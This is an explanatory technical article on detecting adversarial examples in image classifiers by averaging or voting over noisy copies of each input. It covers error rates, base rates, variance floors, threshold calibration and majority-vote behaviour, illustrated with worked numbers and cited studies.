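# Averaging over noisy copies of an input to detect adversarial examples

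## Detecting manipulated inputs with a randomised test

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Some detectors add random noise to each input, measure how the model's output changes, and flag the input if the change looks abnormal. Because the noise is random, such a detector can pass an image on one run and flag it on the next. Many defences therefore make several noisy copies of each input and average or vote over the results.

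The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). It began as a photograph of a panda, which an image classifier labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers shifted every pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, choosing for each the direction that increased the classifier's error. The picture looked the same to a person, but the classifier labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Image models have since changed a great deal, but *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) still lists such alterations among the weaknesses of large pre-trained vision models. It also describes attacks in which images crafted against one model, CLIP, misled other systems that combine vision with language.

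### Classifying and detecting

A defender can try to make the classifier label an altered picture correctly, or can add a detector that rejects the picture without identifying what it shows. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) divides the field this way. Detection looks like the easier task, and researchers took it up largely because correct classification had proved so hard.

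Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the gap between detection and classification is smaller than it looks. A detector is robust on an image up to distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. (Rejecting the clean image counts as a failure; otherwise a detector that rejected everything would be robust.) From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2. When given an image altered by at most ε/2, the classifier uses the detector's label if the detector accepts the image. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of the altered image for an image that the detector accepts, and uses the label of that image. The search always succeeds because the original is within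 range. Any image it finds lies within ε of the original, so the detector's label for it must be right.

The search is far too slow to run on a real network, so Tramèr uses the construction to check whether detectors' claims are plausible. The claims made for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier much more robust than any then known. Tramèr doubts that allowing the classifier to be very slow makes such robustness more plausible, because nobody had found a way to turn extra computation into robustness. The evidence pointed to training data as the bottleneck, and the construction needs no extra data. I find no gap in the theorem, but its scope matters here.

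It covers every possible alteration within the distance, so it does not rule out a detector that catches only the alterations that common attack programs produce.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The detectors covered here compute a detection score for each input and flag the input if the score passes a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. The detection rate is the share of manipulated inputs that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share that it misses.

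The following table uses invented numbers. The scores of 1,000 clean inputs and 1,000 manipulated inputs each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for the clean inputs and 4 for the manipulated ones.

| Threshold | Clean inputs flagged | Manipulated inputs missed | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 100 | 3 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 2.33 | 10 | 47 | 1% | 4.7% |
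| 3.09 | 1 | 181 | 0.1% | 18.1% |

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the two bell curves have to overlap less, and averaging over noisy copies can achieve this by making the curves narrower.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The table gives three points on the curve: a detection rate of 99.7% at 10% false positives, 95.3% at 1% and 81.9% at 0.1%. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen manipulated input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and the invented detector reaches 0.998. The area also counts thresholds that nobody would use, so it can be high even when the detection rate is poor at the low false positive rates that matter in practice.

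In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) ask researchers to report at least the detection rate at 1% false positives, and preferably the whole ROC curve. Accuracy alone is much less informative. On a balanced test set, a detector with 60% accuracy might catch a fifth of the manipulated inputs and never flag a clean one, or catch all of them and flag four fifths of the clean ones. One detector they tested from the literature had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

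### When attacks are rare

Half of the inputs in the table are attacks. In live traffic the share may be tiny. Here is the same detector facing a million inputs, of which one in 10,000 is an attack:

| Threshold | Attacks flagged, out of 100 | Clean inputs flagged, out of 999,900 | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 100 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| 2.33 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 3.09 | 82 | 1,000 | 7.6% |

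At the middle threshold, 99% of the flags were right on the balanced test set. Now fewer than 1% are. If π is the share of attacks in the traffic, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are attacks is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Raising d to 100% while f stays at 1% increases the share of flags that are genuine only from 0.94% to 0.99%. That share depends almost entirely on f. For half of the flags to be genuine, f must fall to about d/10,000. The invented detector reaches that rate only at a threshold near 3.87, where it misses about 45 of the 100 attacks.

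Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, brought this arithmetic to computer security with a medical example. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and the test for it is 99% accurate, only about 1% of positive results are correct. The base-rate fallacy is judging such a test by its error rates alone. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false positive rates of around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions at one in a thousand.

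An ROC curve doesn't show that the share of correct flags falls as attacks become rarer. Each axis is a rate within one group, either attacks or clean inputs, so the curve stays the same however rare attacks are. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives an artificial example with a class ratio of 1 to 100, in which the curve looks excellent but the share of correct flags is too low for many uses.

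Some teams accept the false alarms. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. They preferred to have analysts sift through the alerts because a stricter setting risked missing real attacks. That choice is reasonable where a person reads each alert, but much less attractive where the system automatically refuses every flagged input.

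### Noise as a probe

Random changes to an image affect a classifier's output far less than changes chosen by an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are n pixel values and the weights have average size m. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. If the directions are random, most of the contributions cancel, and with weights of similar size the typical shift is about εm√n. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 150,000 values, the attacker's change shifts the output nearly 400 times as far as a typical random one.

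This explains why clean inputs are stable under noise, but not why manipulated inputs would behave differently. In a strictly linear model, a given draw of noise shifts the output by the same amount for every input. Any difference a noise test detects must therefore come from the nonlinearity of a real network.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, conjectured that common attacks find alterations that fit one exact input too closely, so that noise partly undoes them. They proposed using noise as "a probing instrument" and not as a cure. Write s_y for the model's score for the class y that it has chosen, s_z for its score for some other class z, and η for the noise. The quantity of interest is how far the noise moves the gap between the two:

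[s_z(x + η) − s_y(x + η)] − [s_z(x) − s_y(x)].

This change tends to have no particular direction for a clean image x, but tends to favour the original picture's class for a manipulated one. Measurements by Roth and colleagues make this plausible. In one set of attacks, a manipulated image was only about 7.5% as far from its original as from the nearest other image in the data, and most random directions from it led to the original class.

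Manipulated images were on average slightly farther from the nearest class boundary than clean ones (0.37 versus 0.27), so closeness to a boundary does not seem to explain why they react to noise. Adding noise raised the probability of the original class, but usually not enough to restore the right label. The reaction therefore shows up more reliably in the class scores than in the predicted label.

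All of this was observed on attacks in common use in 2019. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports the criticism that the test wrongly assumes that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them. Carlini and Wagner had already found a similar problem with an earlier detector, which relied on a large statistical difference between clean and manipulated images of handwritten digits. They traced the difference to the border pixels, which are almost always zero in that dataset and which typical attacks happened to change. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. There is a better explanation for the reaction to noise than there was for the border-pixel difference, but nobody has shown that every successful alteration must produce that reaction.

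### Two kinds of attacker

How much this matters depends on what the attacker knows. An unaware attacker does not know there is a detector and designs the input only to fool the model. A defence-aware attacker knows how the detector works and designs the input to both fool the model and pass the detector. Carlini and Wagner also consider an attacker who knows the type of detector but has no access to the trained one.

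A defence can perform very differently against attackers who know about it and attackers who don't. Carlini and Wagner tested a network retrained with an extra class for adversarial examples, a detector that does not use noise. On handwritten digits, it detected 98.5% of attacks by an attacker unaware of the defence. A defence-aware attack succeeded every time, though its alterations were about 10% larger on average.

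*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence a bare minimum. It applies Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows the whole design except for a small secret that the defender can easily replace. Fresh random noise qualifies as such a secret because the attacker can know exactly how the detector generates its noise without being able to predict the next draw.

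### The same image, twice

The defender cannot predict the next draw either. Take the invented detector with its threshold at 2.33, and suppose that each score comes from a single noisy copy. Over many draws, a manipulated image's scores average 2.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6. On the first run it scores 2.9 and the detector flags it. On the second run it scores 2.1 and passes, only because the noise is different. If the scores follow a bell curve, this image passes on about 33% of runs, and two runs disagree about 44% of the time. The noise also affects clean images. One with an average score of 2.0 and the same spread sets off a false alarm on about 29% of runs.

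An attacker can exploit this by sending the same image repeatedly, without knowing anything about the detector. In five attempts, the image has about an 86% chance of passing at least once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. A randomised classifier that labels an input correctly with probability p does so N times in a row with probability only p^N.

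They measured the effect on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, grouped the answers into votes of different sizes, and calculated how often an attacker would succeed by trying repeatedly. Single-copy votes varied most, but even with 100 copies per vote, repeated attempts pushed the accuracy below that of a version that used the same noise every time.

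Fixing the noise in this way prevents retries but doesn't make the test more accurate. A fixed draw makes as many mistakes on average over many inputs as a fresh one, and an image that gets past the fixed draw will get past it every time. To make fewer mistakes, the detector needs a score that depends less on the draw. The two images above have long-run averages of 2.6 and 2.0, which are on the correct sides of the threshold, and averaging over enough noisy copies would bring their scores close to those values.

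## What averaging removes and what it leaves

In the invented detector above, one image's score varied from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 0.6, while the scores of all images of one kind had a standard deviation of 1. If every image's score varies by the same amount between draws, the noise accounts for 0.36 (0.6²) of the total variance of 1, and differences among the images account for the other 0.64. Averaging can remove the 0.36 but not the 0.64, because an image that reacts unusually to noise does so however many copies the detector makes.

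### Two sources of variation

Let m(x) be the long-run average score of input x. The score of a single noisy copy is then

s = m(x) + e,

where e is the effect of that copy's noise and averages zero over many draws. The between-input variance b² is the variance of m(x) among inputs of the same kind, either clean or manipulated. The within-input variance w² is the variance of e for a fixed input. (If some inputs vary more than others, w² is the average over inputs.)

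Now average the scores of n copies. The m(x) part is the same in every copy, so averaging leaves it alone. The n noise effects are independent for a given input, so their sum has variance nw². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which gives w²/n. Because the noise effects average zero for every input, they are uncorrelated with m(x), and the two variances add:

variance of the average score = b² + w²/n.

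This follows from the law of total variance and holds whether or not the scores follow a bell curve. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) applied it to tests of language models, which may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose each answer scores 0 or 1, and the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Then b² is 1/12 and w² is 1/6. Averaging two answers per question cuts the variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of answers cuts it by more than two thirds. The same numbers would apply to a detector that returns only a yes or a no for each copy.

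Language model testers can also shrink the between-question part of the variance by adding questions. For N prompts with M responses each, *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives a variance of b²/N + w²/(NM), in the notation used here. A detector must judge one input at a time, so N is 1 and averaging does not reduce b².

Clean images can differ in their long-run averages. A classifier's output may shift more under noise if the picture is cluttered or resembles two classes than if it clearly shows a single object. Manipulated images also differ in their averages, because noise disrupts some alterations more than others.

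### Error rates and the floor

To turn variances into error rates, suppose that the average scores of clean inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of manipulated inputs follow one of the same width centred on D. Both have standard deviation √(b² + w²/n). Put the threshold midway, at D/2. A false positive is then a clean input whose score lies more than D/2 above its mean, and a miss is a manipulated input whose score lies more than D/2 below its mean. The two are equally likely, and each error rate is

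Φ(−D / (2√(b² + w²/n))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Psychologists use the same formula to study how people detect faint signals. They divide the distance between the means by the standard deviation and call the result d′. In *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, the standard deviation combines noise in the stimulus with noise inside the observer, and an unbiased observer is right with probability Φ(d′/2).

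The table below uses D = 3, b = 1 and w = 2, so a single copy's score depends much more on the noise than on the input. The last two columns set the threshold differently, so that the detector always flags 5% of clean inputs.

| Copies | Standard deviation of the average | Both error rates, threshold midway | Threshold for 5% false positives | Manipulated inputs missed at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
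| 1 | 2.24 | 25.1% | 3.68 | 61.9% |
| 2 | 1.73 | 19.3% | 2.85 | 46.5% |
| 4 | 1.41 | 14.4% | 2.33 | 31.7% |
| 10 | 1.18 | 10.2% | 1.95 | 18.7% |
| 25 | 1.08 | 8.2% | 1.77 | 12.7% |
| 100 | 1.02 | 7.1% | 1.68 | 9.7% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 6.7% | 1.64 | 8.8% |

The bottom row is the error floor. With the threshold midway, it equals Φ(−D/(2b)), which does not depend on w. The remaining errors come from clean inputs whose long-run average is above the threshold and manipulated inputs whose long-run average is below it. Averaging more copies makes the detector misclassify these inputs more consistently.

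How quickly the error approaches the floor depends on the ratio of the two variances. At n = w²/b² copies, noise and differences among inputs contribute equally to the variance. Here that takes four copies, but it can take many more. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared two versions of a language model, trained from the same starting point, on 500 programming problems. The standard error from the models' varying answers was about six times the standard error from the choice of problems, so the two would be equal only after about 36 repetitions.

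A defender can estimate the floor without running thousands of copies. Medical researchers have the same problem with blood tests, where a cheap laboratory method adds random error to each measurement. Wang and Feng (2023), in *A Flexible Method for Diagnostic Accuracy with Biomarker Measurement Error*, give the formula for bell curves of equal width. If A₁ is the area under the ROC curve from one measurement, the area without measurement error is

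Φ(√(1 + w²/b²) · Φ⁻¹(A₁)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. When the two variances are equal, a test with an area of 0.75 would reach 0.83. The detector in the table goes from 0.829 with one copy to 0.983 in the limit, because so much of its variance is noise.

A noisy test can also gain little from having its noise removed. In *Correcting AUC for Measurement Error*, Rosner, Tworoger and Qiu (2015) analysed data on 1,209 Swiss women, using a urine marker of recent painkiller use to identify poor kidney function. The area under the ROC curve was 0.589. Repeated samples showed that random variation accounted for roughly a third to a half of the marker's variance, but correcting for it raised the estimated area to only 0.618, so the marker would have been a poor screening test even if measured perfectly.

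These error formulas assume bell curves, although the variance formula does not. They are easy to adjust for unequal widths. If the average scores have standard deviation s₀ for clean inputs and s₁ for manipulated ones, the threshold that makes the two error rates equal gives an error rate of Φ(−D/(s₀ + s₁)). Irregular shapes are harder to handle. Averaging brings the noise effects closer to a bell curve, but it does not change the shape of the distribution of long-run averages across images. If one clean image in 200 has a long-run average as high as a typical manipulated image's, averaging more copies cannot bring the false positive rate below 0.5% without missing about half of the manipulated images, even if a bell curve fits the other 199 perfectly. Detecting rare attacks requires very low false positive rates, so a few odd clean images can matter more than the overall width of the curve.

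### Resetting the threshold

In the table, the threshold for a 5% false positive rate falls from 3.68 with one copy to 1.95 with ten. Keeping the threshold at 3.68 with ten copies would reduce false positives from 5% to about 0.09% but raise misses from 62% to 72%. With unlimited copies, misses would reach 75%.

This happens because the threshold of 3.68 is above the manipulated inputs' mean score of 3. Most manipulated inputs have a long-run average below the threshold, and the single-copy detector caught many of them only when noise pushed their scores above it. Averaging reduces the noise, so it removes those detections.

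At a fixed threshold, more copies reduce both errors only if the threshold lies between the two means. If it lies above both, false positives fall and misses rise, and if it lies below both, the reverse happens. Even when the threshold lies between the means, it is worth resetting after adding copies. Going from 4 copies to 100 with the threshold kept at 2.33 reduces both errors, to about 1.1% false positives and 25% misses. A defender who can accept 5% false positives could reduce misses to 9.7% by lowering the threshold.

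The opposite mistake is to calibrate the threshold with many copies and then run fewer to save time. A threshold calibrated with ten copies would flag about 19% of clean inputs instead of 5% if the detector used only one copy.

Standardising the scores can hide the problem. In the noise test proposed by Roth and colleagues, each score is a change under noise, minus its mean and divided by its standard deviation. They calculate that standard deviation over clean images and noise draws together, so it includes both b² and w². They then average the standardised scores over the noise, which brings their standard deviation below 1. In the invented detector, it would be 0.53 with ten copies. The usual 1% cutoff for a standard bell curve, 2.33, would then flag almost no clean inputs and miss 97% of the manipulated ones. A cutoff that gave 1% false positives would miss about 42%. Roth and colleagues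 avoid this error by choosing thresholds on held-out examples for a stated false positive rate.

### Independent draws, correlated scores

Two fresh copies of the same input have independent noise, so for a fixed input, the first score doesn't help predict the second. But across a collection of inputs, the scores are correlated because both copies share the same m(x). Their covariance is b² and their correlation is b²/(b² + w²), which is 0.2 in the table's example.

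With the threshold midway, one copy misses 25% of manipulated inputs. Two copies both miss 8.4% of them, compared with the 6.3% expected if misses were independent across the collection. When one copy misses a manipulated input, the next has a 34% chance of missing it too, because that input is more likely than average to be hard to detect. Multiplying single-copy error rates therefore overstates how well a detector performs.

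The same mistake can spoil calibration. A hundred copies of each of 100 clean images are not equivalent to 10,000 clean images, because they measure those 100 images precisely but don't show how other images behave. Miller warns language-model testers against pooling repeated answers in this way. Suppose a team estimates the average clean score by running ten copies of each of 1,000 images through the invented detector. The standard error is 0.037, but treating all 10,000 scores as independent would give 0.022.

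The correlation also lets a defender measure the two variances. The defender runs two noisy copies of each clean input. The covariance between the first and second scores estimates b², and half the average squared difference between them estimates w². Repeating this with manipulated inputs shows whether their variances differ.

If a detector returns only a verdict, the consistency of its verdicts still provides some of this information. Vision researchers use a "double-pass" method for human observers, who cannot report their internal noise. In *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, people saw 25 stimuli and then the same 25 again in a different order. Each person's rate of agreement with their own earlier answers, together with their accuracy, gave the ratio of internal noise to variation in the stimuli. The invented detector, run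 twice with one copy each time, would give the same verdict both times on 67% of inputs. With the same error rate, agreement would be 62% if its scores were independent and 100% if they contained no noise. The gap between 62% and 67% is small, so a reliable estimate would need many inputs.

Averaging over repetitions reduces only the noise that changes between them. Swets, Shipley and colleagues, in *Signal Detection by Human Observers*, played listeners the same faint tone several times against background noise. When the background noise was new each time, d′ grew with the square root of the number of repetitions. When the researchers replayed the same background noise, only the listeners' internal noise could average out. From the smaller gain, they estimated that internal and external noise were about equal. The formula above then implies that replaying the same recording can raise d′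 by a factor of at most √2. A computer usually has no internal noise, so scoring one noisy copy a hundred times is no better than scoring it once.

### Two cases where averaging reveals nothing

Averaging the noisy copies into one image before running the model removes the noise but leaves the attacker's alteration, which is in every copy. It therefore doesn't work as a way to avoid running the model on each copy. If the noise on each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging 100 copies reduces it to 0.01. Apart from small effects where pixel values are cut off at black or white, the average approaches the image that the defender started with. Random masking has a similar outcome. If each pixel has an 80% chance of being kept and otherwise turns black, the average approaches the original image at 80% brightness.

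The defender therefore has to run the model on each copy and average the scores. But if the model is linear, the defender learns nothing from this either. Each draw of noise shifts every input's score by the same amount, and those shifts average to zero, so the long-run average is the score of the original image, which one run without noise would have given exactly. If the detector measures the change in the score instead, the long-run average is zero for both clean and manipulated inputs. D is then 0, and the error formula gives 50% for any number of copies.

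Voting does not avoid this. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves that smoothing a two-class linear classifier returns the same classifier. The noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so the most common answer over many copies is always the answer for the original input.

Averaging can fail to detect manipulated inputs even when the model is nonlinear. For example, if the score is the sum of the squared pixel values, noise with standard deviation σ on each pixel raises the long-run average score by σ² per pixel, whatever the image shows. The score has the same curvature everywhere, so the average change is the same for clean and manipulated inputs. Detection requires a model whose score curves differently around manipulated inputs than around clean ones.

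A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose a clean input lies in the middle of a region where the classifier gives one label, with boundaries 3 units away on either side. A manipulated input lies in the middle of a narrower region, with boundaries only 0.5 units away. Without noise, the classifier gives each input a steady label, so neither looks suspicious. With noise of standard deviation 1, the label changes on 0.3% of the clean input's copies and 62% of the manipulated input's. Averaging over copies therefore reveals the width of the region around each input, which a single run on the original cannot.

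Random noise is just a convenient way to sample the points around an input. Lucas and colleagues attacked randomised smoothing and found that a version with fixed noise patterns became about as robust as the random one once each used roughly five noisy copies of the input. They attribute the robustness to combining the model's answers at several nearby points.

### The size of the noise

In the pocket example, reducing the noise to a standard deviation of 0.1 removes the signal. Fewer than one copy in a million leaves the pocket, so the manipulated input looks as stable as the clean one. Increasing the standard deviation to 10 changes the label on 76% of the clean input's copies and 96% of the manipulated input's, which shrinks the gap between them from 61 percentage points to 20. At any given noise size, using more copies only makes the estimates of these percentages more accurate.

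The number of copies therefore affects only w²/n, the error in estimating an input's long-run average, while the size of the noise changes the long-run averages themselves and so can change D, b and the floor. Similarly, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that repeating a language-model test shrinks random variation but not the effect of a fixed setting such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.

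Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, varied both for a related detector, which uses the median and spread of a score over noisy copies to find pictures unlike those a classifier trained on. They tried four noise sizes, always with 25 copies, and tested attacks that altered each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range to make unfamiliar pictures look familiar.

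| Standard deviation of the noise | Area under the ROC curve, no attack | Area under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.505 |

The smallest noise level worked best without an attack but was much worse than guessing under attack. Under attack, 0.1 was the best of the four noise levels, but only slightly better than guessing. The number of copies made little difference by comparison. With the noise fixed at 0.1, going from 5 copies to 100 changed the area under the curve by less than 0.01 in each of six attack settings. This is consistent with five copies already removing most of the error that averaging can remove.

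Randomised smoothing has a similar trade-off. Cohen and colleagues found that raising the noise from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1.0 allowed guarantees against larger alterations, but lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs from 67% to 57% to 44%.

Reducing the noise usually lowers w, so a defender can get steadier scores with fewer copies, but it can also change what the scores measure. Miller gives an example from language models in which the questions described earlier, whose chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, are all true-or-false. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each question gets the same score, 0 or 1, every time. The within-question variance falls to zero, but the between-question variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average score also changes, from 2/3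 to 3/4.

Suppose a detector measures the average change in a smooth score. When the noise is small, the change in a single copy is roughly proportional to σ, the size of the noise, because it comes mainly from the slope of the score. Averaging removes the slope's contribution and leaves an effect of curvature proportional to σ². Halving the noise therefore halves w but cuts D and b to a quarter. The floor stays the same because it depends on D/b, but reaching a given error rate takes four times as many copies. In networks built from the common ReLU unit, the class scores consist of linear pieces, so noise too small to leave the current piece gives the detector no information.

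The type of noise may matter less than its strength. *APEX* (2026) adds noise to a network's internal activations instead of its input. In tests on ten image classifiers, normal, Laplace and uniform noise had nearly the same effect on the outputs when the noise was strong. That result doesn't cover weak noise or alterations such as masking.

There may be no single best noise level, either. In the pocket example, the right level depends on the width of the pocket, which the defender doesn't know. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) reports that one score computed at a single noise level couldn't completely separate clean from manipulated images because it was too sensitive to that level. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) trains a second model to estimate the best noise level for each image before smoothing.

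## Ways of combining the copies

Running a detector on n noisy copies of an input gives n results, which the detector must combine into one decision. It can average the scores, as above. Many detectors instead count each copy's result as one vote on whether to flag the input, and some measure how much the results differ.

### Majority votes

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than a single voter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement, in which each voter chooses between two options and is independently right with the same probability p. If p is above 1/2, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (with an odd number of voters), and this probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

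To see why, suppose two voters join a jury with an odd number of members. They can change the verdict only if it was decided by a single vote. If all the original votes but the last cancel out, there are two ways this can happen. With probability (1 − p)p², the last vote is wrong and both new voters are right, so they correct the verdict. With probability p(1 − p)², the last vote is right and both new voters are wrong, so they make the verdict wrong. If p is 0.8, these probabilities are 12.8% and 3.2%.

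For an odd number of copies n, the chance that the majority is wrong is

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to (n − 1)/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. If each copy is right with probability 0.8, the error is 20% with one copy, 5.8% with 5, 1.2% with 11 and 0.1% with 21.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler, rougher answer. As Weisstein, in *Hoeffding Inequality*, states it, the sum of n independent results, each between a and b, exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/(n(b − a)²)). The same bound applies to falling short by t. A vote is either 0 or 1, so b − a is 1, and a majority goes wrong only if the number of right votes falls short of its expected value by at least n(p − 1/2). The error is therefore at most

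exp(−2n(p − 1/2)²).

With 21 copies and p = 0.8, this bound gives 2.3%, although the true error is 0.1%. The bound is loose because it holds for any results between 0 and 1, however variable. It still shows that weaker evidence from each copy requires many more copies. Guaranteeing an error below 1% takes 26 copies if p is 0.8 but 922 if p is 0.55.

### Inputs that a vote gets wrong

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that votes are independent, which is doubtful for human jurors because they see the same evidence and can be misled together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version that requires votes to be independent only given everything the voters share. Noisy copies meet this condition exactly, because their noise is independent for a given input.

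Majority voting over n noisy copies helps only if p, the probability that the detector is right on a single copy, is above 1/2 for that particular input. The detector is wrong about some inputs on most draws, and voting makes it wrong about them more often. *Odds Law* (2026) gives Hoeffding's bound for this case: if p is below 1/2, the majority is right with probability at most exp(−2n(1/2 − p)²).

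Suppose each copy is right with probability 0.85 on 90% of inputs and 0.35 on the other 10%. A single copy is still right 80% of the time overall, but voting no longer removes all the error:

| Copies | Error if p is 0.8 for every input | Error if p is 0.85 or 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| No limit | 0% | 10% |

In the last column, the error is lowest at 11 copies and then rises. By that point the vote is almost always right about the easy inputs, so adding copies mostly removes verdicts on the difficult ones that were right by chance. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) observed the same effect in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*. They asked GPT-3.5 the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly and took the most common answer, and on a set of high-school physics questions, accuracy rose and then fell as they added votes.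 Their formula for the best number of votes on a mixture of two kinds of question gives about 10.5 for the example in the table.

The error floor for majority voting is the share of inputs with p below 1/2, plus half of any with p exactly 1/2. This floor can be higher than the error of a single copy. If each copy is wrong 51% of the time on 40% of inputs and never wrong on the rest, one copy has an error of 20.4% but a vote over many copies has an error of 40%. A vote fails only when at least half the copies are wrong, so its error is never more than twice that of one copy. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) notes that contrived cases reach this limit.

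A defender can check whether voting is likely to help by running the model on two noisy copies of each input in a labelled test set. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) proves that if pairs with one right and one wrong answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong answers, a vote of three is certain to beat a single copy, whatever the mixture of inputs. The mixed example meets this condition, with shares of 27.5% and 6.25%.

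The error of a large vote is much harder to predict from two copies. From the same two percentages, Liu's formulas give an error between 11.0% and 14.8% for a three-copy vote, but anywhere from 0% to 20% for a vote with unlimited copies. The second range is so wide because the two percentages don't show how many inputs have p just below 1/2 and how many have it just above.

### How many votes to require

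A detector can flag an input when the share of its noisy copies that are flagged passes some threshold, which need not be half. With more copies, that share settles near the input's flag rate, the probability that a single noisy copy is flagged. If clean inputs all have one flag rate and manipulated inputs all have a higher one, any threshold between the two rates will separate them given enough copies. A majority vote works well only if one half lies between those rates.

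Suppose the detector flags 2% of noisy copies of every clean input and 30% of noisy copies of every manipulated one. A single copy then gives 2% false positives and 70% misses. With 20 copies, the result depends heavily on how many flags the detector requires:

| Flagged copies required, out of 20 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any copy) | 33% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 0.8% |
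| 3 | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 10.7% |
| 11 (a majority) | Almost 0% | 98.3% |

Requiring three flags reduces both error rates compared with using a single copy. A majority vote misses almost all manipulated inputs, and adding copies pushes the miss rate closer to 100%, because each copy of a manipulated input is more likely to pass than to be flagged. The any-copy rule instead flags too many clean inputs, and with 100 copies it would flag 87% of them. The number of flags required therefore has to grow with the number of copies, but it can stay well below half of them. Requiring six flags out of 50 copies brings both error rates below 0.1%.

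A threshold of three flagged copies out of 20 works well because a flag is much stronger evidence than a pass. A copy of a manipulated input is 15 times as likely to be flagged as a copy of a clean one (30% against 2%), but a copy of a clean input is only 1.4 times as likely to pass (98% against 70%). About eight passes cancel one flag, so the evidence balances when about one copy in nine is flagged, or 2.2 out of 20.

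This balance gives clean and manipulated inputs equal weight. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, three flags are far too few to make an attack the more likely explanation. Six flags out of 20 are needed, and a detector that required six would miss about 42% of attacks.

These figures hold only if every manipulated input has the same flag rate. With a single copy, the detector would also miss 70% of manipulated inputs if it always flagged the same 30% and never flagged the others. All copies of an input would then get the same result, so no voting rule could reduce the misses. The defender therefore needs the flag rates of individual inputs, not just their average.

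*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) compares voting rules for deciding from recordings whether speakers at city council meetings are members of the public. The same AI model judged each speaker from three different kinds of input. Accepting a "public" verdict from either of two inputs found the most members of the public (85.4%). Requiring two inputs to agree gave the most trustworthy verdicts (93.0% correct). A majority vote of all three gave the best balance.

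The majority was right 87.7% of the time, while the individual versions were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right 94.3% of the time. The versions made many of the same mistakes, so most of the possible gain was lost, although the study describes their errors as complementary.

### Votes, averages and quantiles

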